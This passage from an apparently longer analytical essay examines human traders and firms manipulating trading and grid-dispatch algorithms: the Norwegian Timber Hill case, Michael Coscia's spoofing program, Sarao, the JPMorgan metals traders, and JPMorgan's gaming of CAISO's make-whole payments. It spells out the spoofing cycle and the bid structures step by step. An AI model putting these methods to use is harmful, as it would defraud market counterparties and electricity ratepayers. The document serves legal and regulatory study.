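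Tønder also did not accept that the harm was limited to Timber Hill. The head of derivatives at the bank DnB NOR Markets had contacted the exchange several times, and price swings in one of the shares had affected derivatives that the bank sold. Tønder thought the small sums were irrelevant because the traders had acted for profit, one on 42 occasions and the other on 30. He doubted that "full openness" was a good description of what they had done, and thought it unclear whether the brokers who accepted their trading approved of the method itself or just didn't mind the small damage in these cases.

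The two opinions agree on the facts and on how to read the statute, but they differ over how much responsibility the owner of a predictable program should bear for what it does once other people work out how it behaves. Kjøde reports that the exchange received many enquiries about whether Timber Hill had a duty of care when it let a machine trade. Prosecutors decided not to charge the firm.

The public sympathized with the traders. AmCham Norway's *Norwegian Day Traders Cleared of Wrongdoing* describes them as Robin Hood figures to the country's trading community. Academic opinion is more mixed. A University of Oslo thesis, *Grensen mellom legitime markedsstrategier og markedsmanipulasjon ved HFT-handel* (2015), argues that even if courts should sometimes stretch a statute to acquit someone, this was perhaps not the right case, because the conduct was clearly manipulative and went on for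 a long time. It also warns that relying on what traders consider acceptable could let self-interested people define market manipulation.

Jakob Arnoldi's 2015 article examines the wider pattern of human traders misleading algorithms. According to Theory, Culture & Society's summary, *Jakob Arnoldi on High Frequency Trading*, the methods in his three cases are very simple and humans see through them immediately, yet regulators increasingly punish them. Arnoldi interprets this as a sign that algorithmic trading has become an established institution, vulnerable enough to need regulatory protection. In an earlier version of the argument, *Algorithmic Trading and a Normative Reconfiguration of Financial Trading*, he suggests that people are more likely to manipulate algorithms than the other way round.

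Tønder's opinion gives a reason for such protection that does not depend on sympathy for the firms. A program that cannot detect its own losses will keep producing bad prices, and other people trade on those prices. The majority worried that protection also reduces the owner's incentive to fix the program. Both effects seem plausible, and the case provides little evidence on which is larger.

### Would the same trades be legal today?

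A month after the acquittal, the prosecutor in the case, Tor Henning Rustan Knudsen, gave a talk asking whether people were now free to manipulate the market when their counterparty was a robot (*Robotsaken*, Knudsen 2012). In his slides, he stressed that all five judges had found that the traders breached the wording of the law, and that the majority had been in doubt. He also pointed to a coming EU regulation.

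That regulation was the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), usually called the Market Abuse Regulation. It repealed the directive behind the Norwegian ban and contains no exemption for trades against a machine. In the consolidated text (European Union, 2024), Article 12 keeps both definitions that the five judges had found to be met, and extends the second to conduct that is *likely* to secure an artificial price. Its examples of manipulation include orders that create a misleading signal, "in particular by entering orders to initiate or exacerbate a trend". The small purchases in the second phase match that description well. Article 15 also bans attempted manipulation, so a trader could be liable even if the robot failed to respond.

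The conduct would therefore almost certainly fall within the ban again. It is harder to say whether a Norwegian court could acquit for the majority's reasons. Article 13 still requires both a legitimate reason and an accepted market practice, and Norway has established no accepted practices, according to Finanstilsynet's *Vedtak om overtredelsesgebyr*, a decision imposing a fine. Webster avoided the same obstacle in 2012 by relying on the unwritten exception, which she supported largely with documents from the drafting of the Norwegian statute.

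Those documents probably count for less now. Norwegian law adopts the regulation by referring to it directly, and the law firm Wiersholm expects EU sources to carry more weight as a result (*Kilder om MAR*). This favours Tønder's argument that Norway was bound to apply a common European standard and could not protect the market less than other countries did. The regulator can also impose an administrative fine without seeking a criminal conviction, as it did in the decision above. A trader who tried the same method today would be unwise to rely on the 2012 judgment.

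## Michael Coscia's decoy orders and the traders who reacted to them

The two Norwegians had to trade with Timber Hill's robot whenever they wanted to move its quotes. Michael Coscia, who owned the American firm Panther Energy Trading, instead influenced other firms' programs with orders he planned to cancel. He placed more than 450,000 of them between August and October 2011 and made $1.4 million.

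In 2013, Coscia and his firm settled with American and British regulators and the Chicago exchange for about $4.5 million in total, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Cleary Gottlieb Discusses Federal Spoofing Conviction*, a law firm's summary of the case. Prosecutors still charged him afterward, and in November 2015 a jury found him guilty of six counts of spoofing and six of commodities fraud. He received a three-year prison sentence. In *USA v. Michael Coscia*, Judge Ripple (2017) upheld the verdict for the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Chicago.

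This was the first conviction under a ban on spoofing that Congress passed in 2010 as part of the Dodd-Frank Act. The Act defines spoofing as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". Anyone who knowingly does this on a futures exchange faces up to ten years in prison. Under the older law on manipulation, the CFTC, which regulates American futures markets, had to prove that a trader had caused an artificial price. The new offence requires only the intent to cancel, so a spoofer is guilty even if the order doesn't move the price. The CFTC's examples of spoofing include placing or cancelling multiple orders to create "an appearance of false market depth" (depth is the quantity waiting in the order book).

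### How the program worked

Coscia traded futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something, such as copper or oil, at an agreed price on a future date. He hired a programmer, Jeremiah Park, to write two programs called Flash Trader and Quote Trader. They ran a cycle like this:

1. Place a small offer slightly above the current price.
2. Place large bids on the other side of the book, each at a higher price than the last, so that they approach the small offer.
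3. Wait for other traders to react to the apparent demand and buy from the small offer.
4. Cancel the large bids.
5. Do the same in reverse, with a small bid and large offers at falling prices, to buy the contracts back for less.

A small order could be as little as five contracts, while a large one could be fifty or more. Ripple gives this example from the copper market, with prices in the exchange's own units:

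| Event | Contracts | Price |
|---|---:|---:|
| Coscia places a small offer | 5 | 32755 |
| He places large bids | 50 or more is typical | 32740, then 32745, then 32750 |
| Someone buys from his small offer | 5 | 32755 |
| He places a small bid | 5 | 32750 |
| He places large offers | 184 in total | 32770, then 32765 |
| Someone sells to his small bid | 5 | 32750 |
| He cancels the large offers | | |

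The sequence took about two-thirds of a second. Coscia gained one tick, the smallest amount by which the copper price could change, on each of five contracts. A tick was five units. He repeated the process tens of thousands of times in various markets. If he did it 20,000 times, he averaged $70 per round.

In the copper example, the price hardly had to move, although Ripple describes the decoys as moving the market to a price that Coscia had created. A market maker who sold at 32755 and bought back at 32750 would have earned the same tick, but would have had to wait for a buyer and then a seller, and the price might have moved away in the meantime. The decoys may mainly have shortened that wait. A trading program that predicts a price rise from heavy demand may buy at 32755 immediately, before the offer disappears.

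Coscia gave a similar account. In a deposition for the CFTC, he said he had watched the screen and noticed more trading in a "lopsided market", with a larger order on one side than on the other. In effect, he had noticed that other traders responded to order-book imbalance, which he could change whenever he liked.

Coscia could lose money if somebody traded with a decoy. If another trader had bought all 184 contracts in the copper example and the price had then risen by one tick, he would have lost as much as he made in about 37 successful rounds. The program therefore cancelled the large orders when a timer ran out, when somebody filled part of a large order, or when somebody completely filled the small one. The decoys stayed in the market for 100 to 450 milliseconds, according to trial judge Leinenweber's *Memorandum Opinion and Order*. Park testified that the short timer was meant to reduce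 the risk of a fill.

### What the other firms saw and lost

Coscia had asked Park for a program that would act "like a decoy" and that he could use to "pump" the market. Park took this to mean that Coscia wanted to "get a reaction from the other algorithms". The Norwegians had studied one robot, but Coscia was trading anonymously against many firms. He only needed some of them to buy when the order book filled with bids and sell when it filled with offers, so he did not have to know any one firm's response rule.

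Traders from several of these firms testified. As Leinenweber summarizes it, some said the large orders had influenced their trading, or could have, given their algorithms' settings. Ripple cites testimony that the decoys led firms to fill the small orders and tricked algorithms into treating the market as oversupplied.

The witnesses reported widely different losses. Anand Twells of Citadel said his firm lost $480 in 400 milliseconds. Hovannes Dermenchyan of Teza Technologies reported losing $10,000 over an hour, and Alexander Gerko of XTX Markets said his firm "probably lost low hundreds of thousands of dollars".

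Because futures trading is anonymous, none of these traders could have known that Coscia was on the other side. Prosecutors later connected him to their trades by matching his user identities to the trading records. Nobody calculated the total loss. Ripple accepted Coscia's $1.4 million gain as a substitute, reasoning that anyone who traded with one of the small orders got a distorted price and so lost money. Coscia objected that a trader's profit or loss is known only once the position is closed, and that many futures traders hold other positions that offset a loss. Ripple answered that a victim who had sensibly insured against a loss had still suffered one. That seems right, but the $1.4 million is still an imprecise measure of the loss, because a firm that was about to buy five copper contracts anyway might have lost only a tick on each.

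Dermenchyan noticed unusual trading one day, did a little research, and concluded that somebody was placing the large orders to induce others to trade. So a person could recognize the pattern from anonymous market data, at least when it was repeated many times. Dermenchyan said that he saw it 4,000 times that day. Coscia replied that he had entered only 1,836 orders, but Leinenweber thought the discrepancy would not have changed the verdict. Some traders reacted by leaving the market, which protected them from the decoys but also cost them whatever they would have earned from ordinary trading.

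### "Everyone cancels"

Coscia's main defence was that high-frequency traders cancel almost all their orders. On appeal, his lawyers put the figure at 98% and said nothing tangible distinguished his intentions from those of other traders.

Kim, McGill and colleagues (2018) developed this argument in *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, when they asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. They point out that the price of gold futures once changed 89 times in one second, so an order that made sense when a trader placed it can be out of date a few milliseconds later. They also list accepted strategies in which traders plan to cancel orders. One trader may bid for 100 contracts and have the program cancel the rest as soon as two have traded. Another may place small "ping" orders across many markets to detect hidden orders, expecting to cancel most of them. They say each of Coscia's three triggers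 is a common and permitted feature of trading programs. According to FindKnowDo's *Law Professors Urge Supreme Court to Overturn Conviction in Spoofing Case*, two law professors, Filler and Markham, supported the petition with a similar argument.

The best reply in the evidence comes from comparing Coscia's large orders with his own small ones:

| Exchange | Large orders filled | Small orders filled |
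|---|---:|---:|
| Chicago Mercantile Exchange | 0.08% | 35.61% |
| Intercontinental Exchange | 0.5% | about 52% |

Coscia's small orders were about 100 times as likely to trade as his large ones on one exchange and about 445 times as likely on the other. If he had simply cancelled a lot, as other fast traders do, both columns should be low. John Redman, a compliance director at the Intercontinental Exchange, said that people normally place orders of roughly one size and have one cancellation rate. Coscia was the only trader he had looked at in that period with two sizes and two completely different rates. Hendrik Bessembinder, an expert witness for the prosecution, said the small orders had a remarkably high fill rate even compared with those of other high-frequency traders, as one would expect if the decoys were working.

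Only 0.57% of Coscia's large orders lasted more than a second, compared with 65% of those from other high-frequency traders. His average order was about 16 times the size of his average trade, while the ratio for other participants was between 0.9 and 2.6.

Ripple reports that Coscia's cancellations made up 96% of all Brent crude futures cancellations on the Intercontinental Exchange during the two months he used his software. This figure looks doubtful because Brent is one of the most heavily traded oil contracts, Coscia placed only about 31,600 orders on that exchange in the period, and other fast traders were presumably cancelling most of theirs. The witness may have meant a narrower category, such as cancelled large orders, but the case against Coscia doesn't depend on this number.

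Ripple's legal answer was that the Act punishes traders who already intend to cancel an order when they place it. Someone who places a stop-loss order, which sells a holding if the price reaches a chosen level, may hope that this never happens but wants the sale if it does. Coscia, in Ripple's view, always intended to cancel. Coscia's lawyers could reply that his program, too, cancelled only under certain conditions, but nothing that could happen in the market would have made it leave a large order there to trade. If nobody touched the large order, a timer cancelled it. If the small order filled, the program cancelled the large one, and if somebody began to fill the large order, the program cancelled what was left.

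A trader who bids for 100 contracts and stops after buying two is different, because they want those two. Leinenweber allowed for this by instructing the jurors that they could convict only if Coscia had intended to cancel the entire order and had not placed it as part of a good-faith attempt to trade at least some of it.

Coscia also pointed out that other traders sometimes filled his large orders. The government answered in *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (Francisco, Cronan and Ellickson, 2018) that this showed only that his plan to cancel them had occasionally failed. The program's design supports this answer, since it cancelled the rest of an order after a partial fill. On 14 May 2018, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case (SCOTUSblog, *Coscia v. United States*).

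Coscia's was an easy case, partly because his programmer testified that he had asked for a decoy. Few other spoofing prosecutions will have such testimony, and the ruling offers less help with harder cases. CLS Blue Sky Blog notes that the opinion leaves open whether an average order five times the size of the average trade would also have been suspicious.

The other firms' programs also had much less information than the jury. The exchange knows which trader placed each order, but everybody else sees the orders without names. A trading program therefore cannot calculate the fill rates in the table above from the order book. It could learn that large orders often vanish within half a second and give less weight to new large orders, but it would then react more slowly to genuine demand.

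### What was false about a real order?

Coscia's lawyer Karen Seymour said, "There was no illusion, because the orders were real," according to the Chicago Sun-Times' *Brooklyn native found guilty in spoofing case in Chicago* (2015). She was right that the orders were real. The exchange correctly reported an offer of 184 copper contracts, and anyone fast enough could have bought them. Ripple, quoting the government, replied that the argument "confuses illusory orders with an illusion of market movement". Other traders had wrongly concluded from the orders that somebody wanted to sell 184 contracts.

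The decoys were therefore induced values. A large order usually does come from someone willing to trade, so a program that never drew that conclusion would be ignoring useful information.

Seymour's point needs qualifying, because the program withdrew a large order after a partial fill. The exchange would have honoured the displayed size, but only for a trader who bought all 184 contracts at once. Someone who bought a few at a time would probably have found most of them gone after the first purchase.

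The ban on spoofing requires only an intent to cancel, so prosecutors can use it without showing that a real order can be a false statement. Fraud charges do raise that question, but prosecutors have often brought them as well, partly because of timing. The spoofing ban took effect in 2011 and has a five-year time limit for prosecution, whereas wire fraud (fraud that uses electronic communication) has been a crime since 1952 and has a ten-year limit if it affects a bank.

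James Vorley and Cedric Chanu, two precious-metals traders at Deutsche Bank, argued that they had made no false statement because merely placing an order does not tell the market that you intend it to trade. The trial judge, Tharp, held in his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* that an implied falsehood is enough for wire fraud, and he left it to the jury to decide whether their orders had implied anything untrue. The jury convicted them, and the Seventh Circuit affirmed in a 2022 opinion by Flaum, which is reprinted in an *Appendix* to their petition to the Supreme Court.

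In August 2025, the same court returned to the question in *United States v. Gregg Smith*, a case against three former JPMorgan precious-metals traders, Gregg Smith, Michael Nowak and Christopher Jordan. Judge Kirsch (2025) describes much the same method as Coscia's, except that the three entered their orders by hand. In a set of 100 trading episodes, others filled 0.18% of Smith's decoys by quantity and 79.11% of his genuine orders. For Nowak, the figures were 0.22% and 90.11%. Jordan told the FBI that he had spoofed partly "to outperform the algorithms". Since the three typed their orders, steering a fast program evidently did not require Coscia's speed.

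A colleague testified that he once saw Smith throw his glasses at the screen when somebody filled one of his decoys. Both sides could use this story, because it shows that the order was real enough to have consequences for Smith and that he did not want anyone to accept it.

The three traders argued that spoofing misrepresents supply and demand, but not the thing being sold. The people who traded with them got the contracts they had agreed to buy, at the agreed price. On this view, placing a decoy order is like exaggerating how many other buyers are interested in a house, which American courts have treated as bargaining and not as fraud. Kirsch rejected this argument, relying on *Kousisis*, a Supreme Court decision from earlier in 2025. In that case, a painting contractor had won public work by falsely promising to buy supplies from a disadvantaged business. The Court held that using a material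 lie to trick someone into a contract to hand over money or property can be fraud even if it causes no economic loss.

Kirsch added that the traders would have lost even without *Kousisis*, because spoofing deceives a whole market, not just one negotiating partner. He said the deception lay in the gap between "the public perception of the intent to trade and the private intent to cancel", a phrase Brennan (2023) used in *USA v. John Pacilio*, another precious-metals case. Smith and Nowak also made a version of Coscia's argument about conditions, saying they had intended to cancel only if the order on the other side filled. The court upheld all the convictions.

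Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that defends such cases, suggests that the ruling is too simple. It argues that a decoy order is hard to call a false statement, because the trader would have had to honour it if somebody had accepted. Older cases offer this view some support. In *United States v. Radley*, a Texas court dismissed charges over bids for propane because the defendants were willing and able to go through with every bid. Those defendants completed the trades when sellers accepted, but Coscia had written rules to avoid completing trades on his decoy orders.

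Quinn Emanuel's objection shows that a decoy carries a risk, but a risky act can still be intended to mislead. In poker, a player who bluffs bets real chips and loses them if someone calls with a better hand. Nobody considers this fraud, because the rules allow it and the other players don't treat a bet as a promise about the cards. The exchange's rules are different. An official from CME Group, which runs the Chicago exchange, testified at Jordan's trial that every order must represent a true intent to buy or sell. If traders can rely on that rule, then placing an order implies something about the trader's intentions, and a decoy makes the implication false. (She conceded that the rule prosecutors relied on did not use the word "spoofing", and Jordan had said that he didn't think he was doing anything wrong.)

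The exchange does, however, let traders hide part of an order. An "iceberg" order displays only a small part of its full size so that the market does not move against a large buyer or seller. Iceberg orders may lead other traders to underestimate supply or demand, just as decoys lead them to overestimate it. Ripple accepted iceberg orders because the traders who place them want them filled. This distinction is clear enough in law but of limited use to a program reading the order book, since either kind of order may mislead it. The distinction also only partly explains the Norwegian acquittal, which was a close decision even though those traders wanted every order filled.

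### Navinder Sarao and the 2010 crash

Navinder Sarao, a British trader, is probably the best-known spoofer. US authorities accused him of using a program to spoof the market in stock-index futures and of contributing to the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. He later pleaded guilty to manipulating the futures market. The plea establishes that he spoofed, but not that his orders caused the crash. Showing causation would require knowing what other traders and their programs would have done that afternoon without him, yet people often cite the case as proof that decoys can crash a market.

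Sarao's software seems to have limited the danger of an unwanted fill differently from Coscia's, by keeping his orders at the back of the queue. Exchanges commonly fill the earliest orders at a given price first, so an order that keeps returning to the back is among the last to trade but stays visible to every program that counts the bids and offers. The programmer, Jitesh Thakkar, contended that Sarao had told him only that he wanted to keep his orders at the back of the book. Perkins Coie, a law firm, reports that Thakkar received $24,000 for the software, while Sarao made millions.

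## JPMorgan's bids and the software that dispatches California's power plants

Coscia's decoys worked because other firms' programs made a wrong inference from them. Between September 2010 and November 2012, the bank JPMorgan steered California's dispatch software, which selected the cheapest set of power plants from the bids it received without inferring anyone's intentions. JPMorgan found bids that made expensive plants look cheap, and the state's grid operator then had to pay well above the market price for them.

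Most of the facts come from *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale electricity markets in the United States. On 30 July 2013, FERC approved a $410 million settlement with a JPMorgan subsidiary. The subsidiary admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied breaking any rules.

JPMorgan got most of the plants in 2008, when it bought the failing investment bank Bear Stearns. They were gas-fired steam plants from the 1950s and 1960s, which cost more to run than modern ones, and JPMorgan had to pay about $170 million a year in rent on them until 2018. It had sublet them until at least the end of 2010. In January 2010 it rented two more units, Huntington Beach 3 and 4, partly to gain experience in the California market before it got the others back. For eight months it tried various ways of bidding,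 but the grid operator rarely used the two units and they lost money.

### How the software chooses plants

The grid operator, the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), holds a daily auction for the next day's electricity, and every bid consists of numbers. A plant's owner states a price for starting the plant, a price for running it at its minimum output (the lowest level at which it can run reliably), and a price for each megawatt-hour (MWh) above that. The software finds the set of plants that meets demand at the lowest total bid cost over 24 hours. A second market adjusts this plan on the day. An owner who has already sold energy can buy some of it back at the current price and produce less.

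All plants at one location receive the same market price per MWh, whatever they bid. Only bids for energy above minimum output can set this price, so it may not cover what a plant spends on starting up and running at its minimum. When a plant's market revenue for the day falls short of its bid, CAISO therefore pays the difference, which is called a make-whole payment. In one FERC example, a plant bids $5,000 for its minimum output of 50 MWh, or $100 per MWh, and the market price is $30 per MWh, so CAISO adds $70 per MWh.

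CAISO's *Tariff Revision and Request for Expedited Treatment* (2011) explains that without the rule, owners would probably add their fixed costs to their energy bids, and the market price would no longer reflect the cost of producing one more MWh. But the payment guaranteed that a plant would recover its bid rather than its actual cost, and CAISO let owners bid up to twice the estimated cost of minimum output, to allow for expenses the estimate had missed.

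### Strategy A

FERC investigated twelve bidding strategies and called the first Strategy A. Under it, JPMorgan asked the highest price allowed for the minimum output of Huntington Beach 3, which was $8,199 for 91 MWh. That is about $90 per MWh, twice the estimated cost of $45, when day-ahead market prices averaged $30 to $35. For energy above the minimum, JPMorgan bid the lowest price allowed, minus $30 per MWh, in effect offering to pay CAISO $30 for every extra MWh it took.

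The following illustration shows why the combined bid looked cheap. The prices are JPMorgan's, but the 100 MWh is an invented round number.

| Energy offered for one hour | MWh | Price per MWh | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Minimum output | 91 | about $90 | $8,199 |
| Energy above the minimum | 100 | −$30 | −$3,000 |
| Both together | 191 | about $27 | $5,199 |

An average of $27 is below the market price, so the unit appears to be worth running. At its full output of about 225 MWh an hour, the average falls to about $19.

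JPMorgan was unlikely to pay the $30, because a plant that bids minus $30 still receives the market price, which is almost always positive. On the day, JPMorgan offered to buy back the energy above the minimum for around 120% of the day-ahead price. This was usually a little more than the current price, so the software often cut the unit to its minimum output. The unit then produced only the 91 MWh an hour at $90, and none of the cheap energy that had got it scheduled.

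### The error in the payment formula

This would not have been profitable without a mistake in how CAISO calculated the make-whole payment. In 2006 FERC had told CAISO not to compensate plants for energy they failed to deliver. CAISO responded by calculating how much of its schedule each plant had delivered:

$$\text{delivery factor} = \frac{M - L}{D - L}$$

Here *M* is the energy the plant actually produced, *L* is its minimum output, and *D* is the amount it sold the day before. The factor is 1 for a plant that delivers everything it sold and 0 for one that runs at its minimum. CAISO multiplied a plant's day-ahead revenue by this factor before comparing it with the plant's costs. For a plant at minimum output, CAISO therefore counted none of the day-ahead revenue, not even the money for the minimum output the plant had delivered, but still counted the full price of that output as a cost.

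Mark Rothleder, CAISO's director of market analysis, gave an example in testimony attached to the 2011 filing. A plant can produce up to 400 MWh in an hour and has a minimum of 100 MWh. Running at the minimum costs $5,000, but the owner asks $10,000 for it and bids minus $30 per MWh for the other 300 MWh. The bid for all 400 MWh totals $1,000, or $2.50 per MWh. The market price is $35 per MWh on both days, and the owner offers $40 per MWh to buy back the 300 MWh.

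| Item | Amount |
|---|---:|
| Sale of 400 MWh the day before, at $35 | $14,000 |
| Purchase of 300 MWh on the day, at $35 | −$10,500 |
| Cost of producing 100 MWh | −$5,000 |
| Result at market prices | −$1,500 |
| Make-whole payment | $8,500 |
| Profit | $7,000 |

The formula started with a cost of $10,000 and revenue of zero. It then deducted $1,500, because the owner had offered $40 per MWh for the 300 MWh and paid $35. This deduction explains why JPMorgan bid just above the market price. A higher offer would have made the buy-back more certain, but in this example any offer above about $68 per MWh would have reduced the payment to zero. If the formula had counted the $14,000 of revenue, the payment would have been zero and the plant would have lost $1,500.

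Rothleder puts the plant's total receipts at $22,500, but this leaves out the $10,500 it spent buying energy back. The correct total is $12,000 for 100 MWh, or $120 per MWh, from a plant that the software had selected at $2.50.

### The profits

Strategy A made the loss-making Huntington Beach units very profitable. The table gives FERC's figures for six months and, as a check, for one unit on one day.

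| | Both units, September 2010 to March 2011 | Unit 4, 22 September 2010 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Market revenue, after buy-backs | $21.9 million | $71,962 |
| Gas and other operating costs | $29.5 million | $106,567 |
| Result at market prices | −$7.6 million | −$34,605 |
| Make-whole payments | $34.6 million | $159,987 |
| Profit before rent | $27.0 million | $125,382 |

The single day shows the same pattern. If unit 4 produced 91 MWh every hour that day, it received about $106 per MWh and spent about $49, close to the official cost estimate of $45.

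In October 2010, the team behind the strategy gave executives a "blue sky" projection. If JPMorgan could keep making similar bids with similar results, its California plants might earn $1.5 billion to $2 billion by 2018, after rent.

JPMorgan could not see other generators' bids but did not need to, because CAISO told it every day whether the software had selected its units, for how much energy and at what price. FERC's enforcement staff concluded that JPMorgan could usually predict the software's response after testing a strategy. CAISO also published the payment formula in a manual. One member of JPMorgan's team, John Bartholomew, may have known about the weakness before he joined in July 2010. The blogger Martens (2014), quoting an exhibit from a US Senate investigation, reports that Bartholomew stated on his résumé that he had "identified a flaw in the market mechanism Bid Cost Recovery",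 which is CAISO's name for make-whole payments.

CAISO passes these payments on to electricity buyers. From August 2010 to February 2011 the payments totalled $132 million, and CAISO linked 43% of that to this way of bidding. The sum was small in a $9 billion market, but the change was easy to see because monthly payments, which had ranged from $5 million to $11 million, reached $16 million in December. CAISO began to investigate in January.

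### Why a better optimiser would have made the same choice

A market maker that raises its quotes because of a decoy order has made a bad forecast, and a program better at recognizing decoys would avoid the loss. California's software selected the cheapest set of units based on the bids, without forecasting JPMorgan's behaviour. The bids were real offers and the unit did belong in that set, so a more powerful optimiser would have selected it too, perhaps more reliably.

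The problem was that CAISO had set the software to minimise the total of the bids, while customers paid the market price plus make-whole payments. The two totals are normally close, because a plant that bids its costs receives roughly its costs. JPMorgan found bids that made them differ widely, as with the $2.50 and the $120 in Rothleder's example. Even a correct forecast that JPMorgan would buy the energy back would not have changed the software's choice, because its objective counted neither the buy-back nor the make-whole payment.

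JPMorgan's bids were induced values. Checking them for accuracy would have found nothing wrong, because the rules allowed a power plant owner to ask for twice the estimated cost and to bid minus $30.

### One repair after another

CAISO first fixed the formula in March 2011, so that it counted all of a plant's day-ahead revenue if the software cut the plant below its day-ahead schedule. The suspicious bidding stopped for about ten days. It returned in a modified form on 1 April, according to CAISO's *Tariff Revision and Request for Waiver of Sixty Day Notice Requirements* (2011).

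The most profitable new version worked because the software planned each day separately. JPMorgan bid minus $30 for the last hours of one day, and the software scheduled its units at high output. Once the software had fixed that schedule, JPMorgan bid $999 in the next day's auction for the hours between midnight and 2 a.m. A steam plant can reduce its output only gradually, so the software had to ramp the units down slowly after midnight. CAISO paid $999 per MWh for this energy, when the market price was about $12. From 1 April to 18 June, JPMorgan took in about $49 million, including $26 million of make-whole payments, and spent about $29 million on gas and other operating costs.

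Unlike Strategy A, this version exploited a limitation of the software. CAISO acknowledged that a program able to look past midnight would have started reducing the units' output earlier.

Another version worked on people as well as software. JPMorgan sold CAISO reserve services for $1. Its units could provide these reserves only when running well above their minimum output. JPMorgan then offered energy at $999 per MWh on the day, so the software cut the units to their minimum. CAISO's dispatchers had to order the units back up by hand and pay the $999 price. FERC's *Order Accepting Tariff Revisions and Order of Non-Public, Formal Investigation* (2011) reports that such orders cost $3.6 million in 24 hours spread over five days. The dispatchers almost certainly knew the price, but they needed the reserves. CAISO later avoided most of these orders by buying extra reserves elsewhere, but it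 said this made the grid less reliable.

FERC accepted another CAISO repair in late May 2011. In June, CAISO removed the payments for slow descents after midnight and limited what it would pay for the manual orders. It also closed a related gap that let an owner commit a plant to run in certain hours at any price, then ask a high price for the hours in between, when the plant could not change its output fast enough to stop. CAISO's analysts had worked out this strategy themselves, and CAISO wrote that it had not yet observed anyone using it. But they had missed a case in their own data. FERC's 2013 order shows that JPMorgan had used the strategy in January, committing two plants every third hour and charging $73 to $98 per MWh in between.

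JPMorgan also tried several strategies in the Midwest, where a separate operator, MISO, runs the market. Once, after learning that the software would run its Michigan plant on a Sunday night, JPMorgan changed the plant's minimum running time from 4 hours to 20 and raised its Monday prices to $1,000 per MWh. The plan would have brought in about $2.5 million for $123,000 worth of gas, but a human operator overrode the software. The 20-hour figure was falsified, and JPMorgan's own compliance staff wrote that it did not match the equipment. Another time, JPMorgan alternated low and high bids every hour. MISO's system scheduled the plant as JPMorgan had hoped but blocked make-whole payments while the plant was changing its output, and JPMorgan lost $139,000 in a day.

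JPMorgan's bids prompted five rule changes in 2011 and 2012. The bank began ten of its twelve strategies while FERC's enforcement staff were already investigating, and at least three of those ten began in January or February 2011, before the first rule change. JPMorgan therefore seems to have been looking for weaknesses all along, not just when CAISO fixed one.

The midnight problem is the clearest case of an incomplete repair. The June 2011 change removed one payment that depended on it, but the software still planned one day at a time. In 2012 JPMorgan bid minus $30 for the last three hours of a day, this time for units that had to run for at least 24 hours once started. The software switched them on, and CAISO often had to keep them running for 21 hours the next day at twice their estimated cost.

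Each repair made a particular set of bids unprofitable. But the software still minimised the total of the bids, which differed from what customers paid, so an owner could look for another way to profit from the difference. A repair that limits the payment for a whole class of situations should leave fewer such opportunities. By 2012 CAISO had a rule of this type, which let it pay the market rate instead of a plant's bid in certain cases when it needed the plant for reliability. *ISO declares FERC-ordered settlement with JPMorgan vindication for California ratepayers* (2013) credits this rule with preventing $227 million of excess costs in 2012, almost all of it from JPMorgan's units. That is CAISO's own estimate, from a press release celebrating the settlement, but it is more than six times what the Huntington Beach units had collected in make-whole payments under Strategy A.

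### The redesign, and batteries

Pacific Gas and Electric, a large Californian utility, had asked for a "holistic solution" in 2011. CAISO replied that there was no evidence of a fundamental flaw in the design, but two years later it proposed broader changes, mainly to accommodate more wind and solar power. FERC's *Order Conditionally Accepting Tariff Revisions* (2013) approved them that December.

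CAISO would now calculate make-whole payments separately for the day-ahead and real-time markets. It would also check every ten minutes whether a plant was following instructions. If a plant failed four of the previous twelve checks by straying more than 10% in a direction that raised its payments, CAISO would calculate its real-time costs from the market price instead of its bid. A "catch-all" clause let CAISO take back any overpayment that resulted from an unforeseen use of the delivery factor, although CAISO would still have to notice it.

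CAISO lowered the minimum bid from minus $30 to minus $150, which could have made Strategy A easier. It did so because an average wind farm received about $130 per MWh from subsidies and contracts, and so would not cut its output for $30. Bringing the average price of JPMorgan's 91 MWh down to $30 takes about 91 more MWh at minus $30, but only about 30 more at minus $150. The redesign therefore relied on the payment rules to make such bids pointless. A group of six Californian cities warned that the redesign might allow new gaming strategies.

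The next problem came from batteries, whose capacity in CAISO's markets grew from about 500 megawatts in 2020 to more than 10,000 in October 2024. Make-whole payments exist largely to cover the costs of starting a plant and running it at its minimum output, and a battery has neither cost. McCormick (2022) reports in *FERC Accepts CAISO Proposal to Correct Payment Overcollections by Storage Resources* that FERC approved a first correction in 2022. A second followed in January 2025.

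FERC's *Order Accepting Tariff Revisions* (2025) describes how a battery's owner could increase make-whole payments. The owner sells energy for a later hour, then bids so that the battery discharges too early. When the hour arrives, the battery is too empty to deliver, so the software makes the owner buy the energy back, which can trigger a payment. Batteries received about $58 million in make-whole payments between January 2022 and September 2024, about 8% of the total, although they supplied only 1.7% of the energy. FERC does not say how much of this came from deliberate bidding, and some of it surely didn't.

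The 2025 fix compares a battery's bid with estimates based on market prices and the battery's likely costs, and uses whichever leads to the smaller payment. CAISO's market monitor said this would reduce gaming but not eliminate it, because batteries would still be compensated when they ran out of charge. FERC called the change "a reasonable first step".

### Did JPMorgan break the rules?

JPMorgan agreed to pay a $285 million penalty and give up $125 million in alleged profits. Because it settled, no court tested FERC's argument that the bids were fraudulent.

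FERC's enforcement staff said the bids "falsely appeared economic" to the software. JPMorgan expected them to lose money at market prices and made them only to collect payments meant for owners who bid in good faith. FERC can find manipulation without a breach of a specific market rule, because no list of forbidden acts could anticipate every scheme. It also holds that conduct can deceive without any false statement.

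*FERC Approves Enforcement Settlement Regarding California Bidding Practices*, by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, points out that the bids and the software's responses appeared to follow CAISO's rules, and that JPMorgan was using payment formulas that were "entirely objective". CAISO itself had written in March 2011 that its rules permitted both the high minimum-output price and the negative bids. According to *Ferc targets power market gaming with JP Morgan fine*, compliance specialists and former FERC officials thought that regulators might previously have treated exploiting such design flaws as legal.

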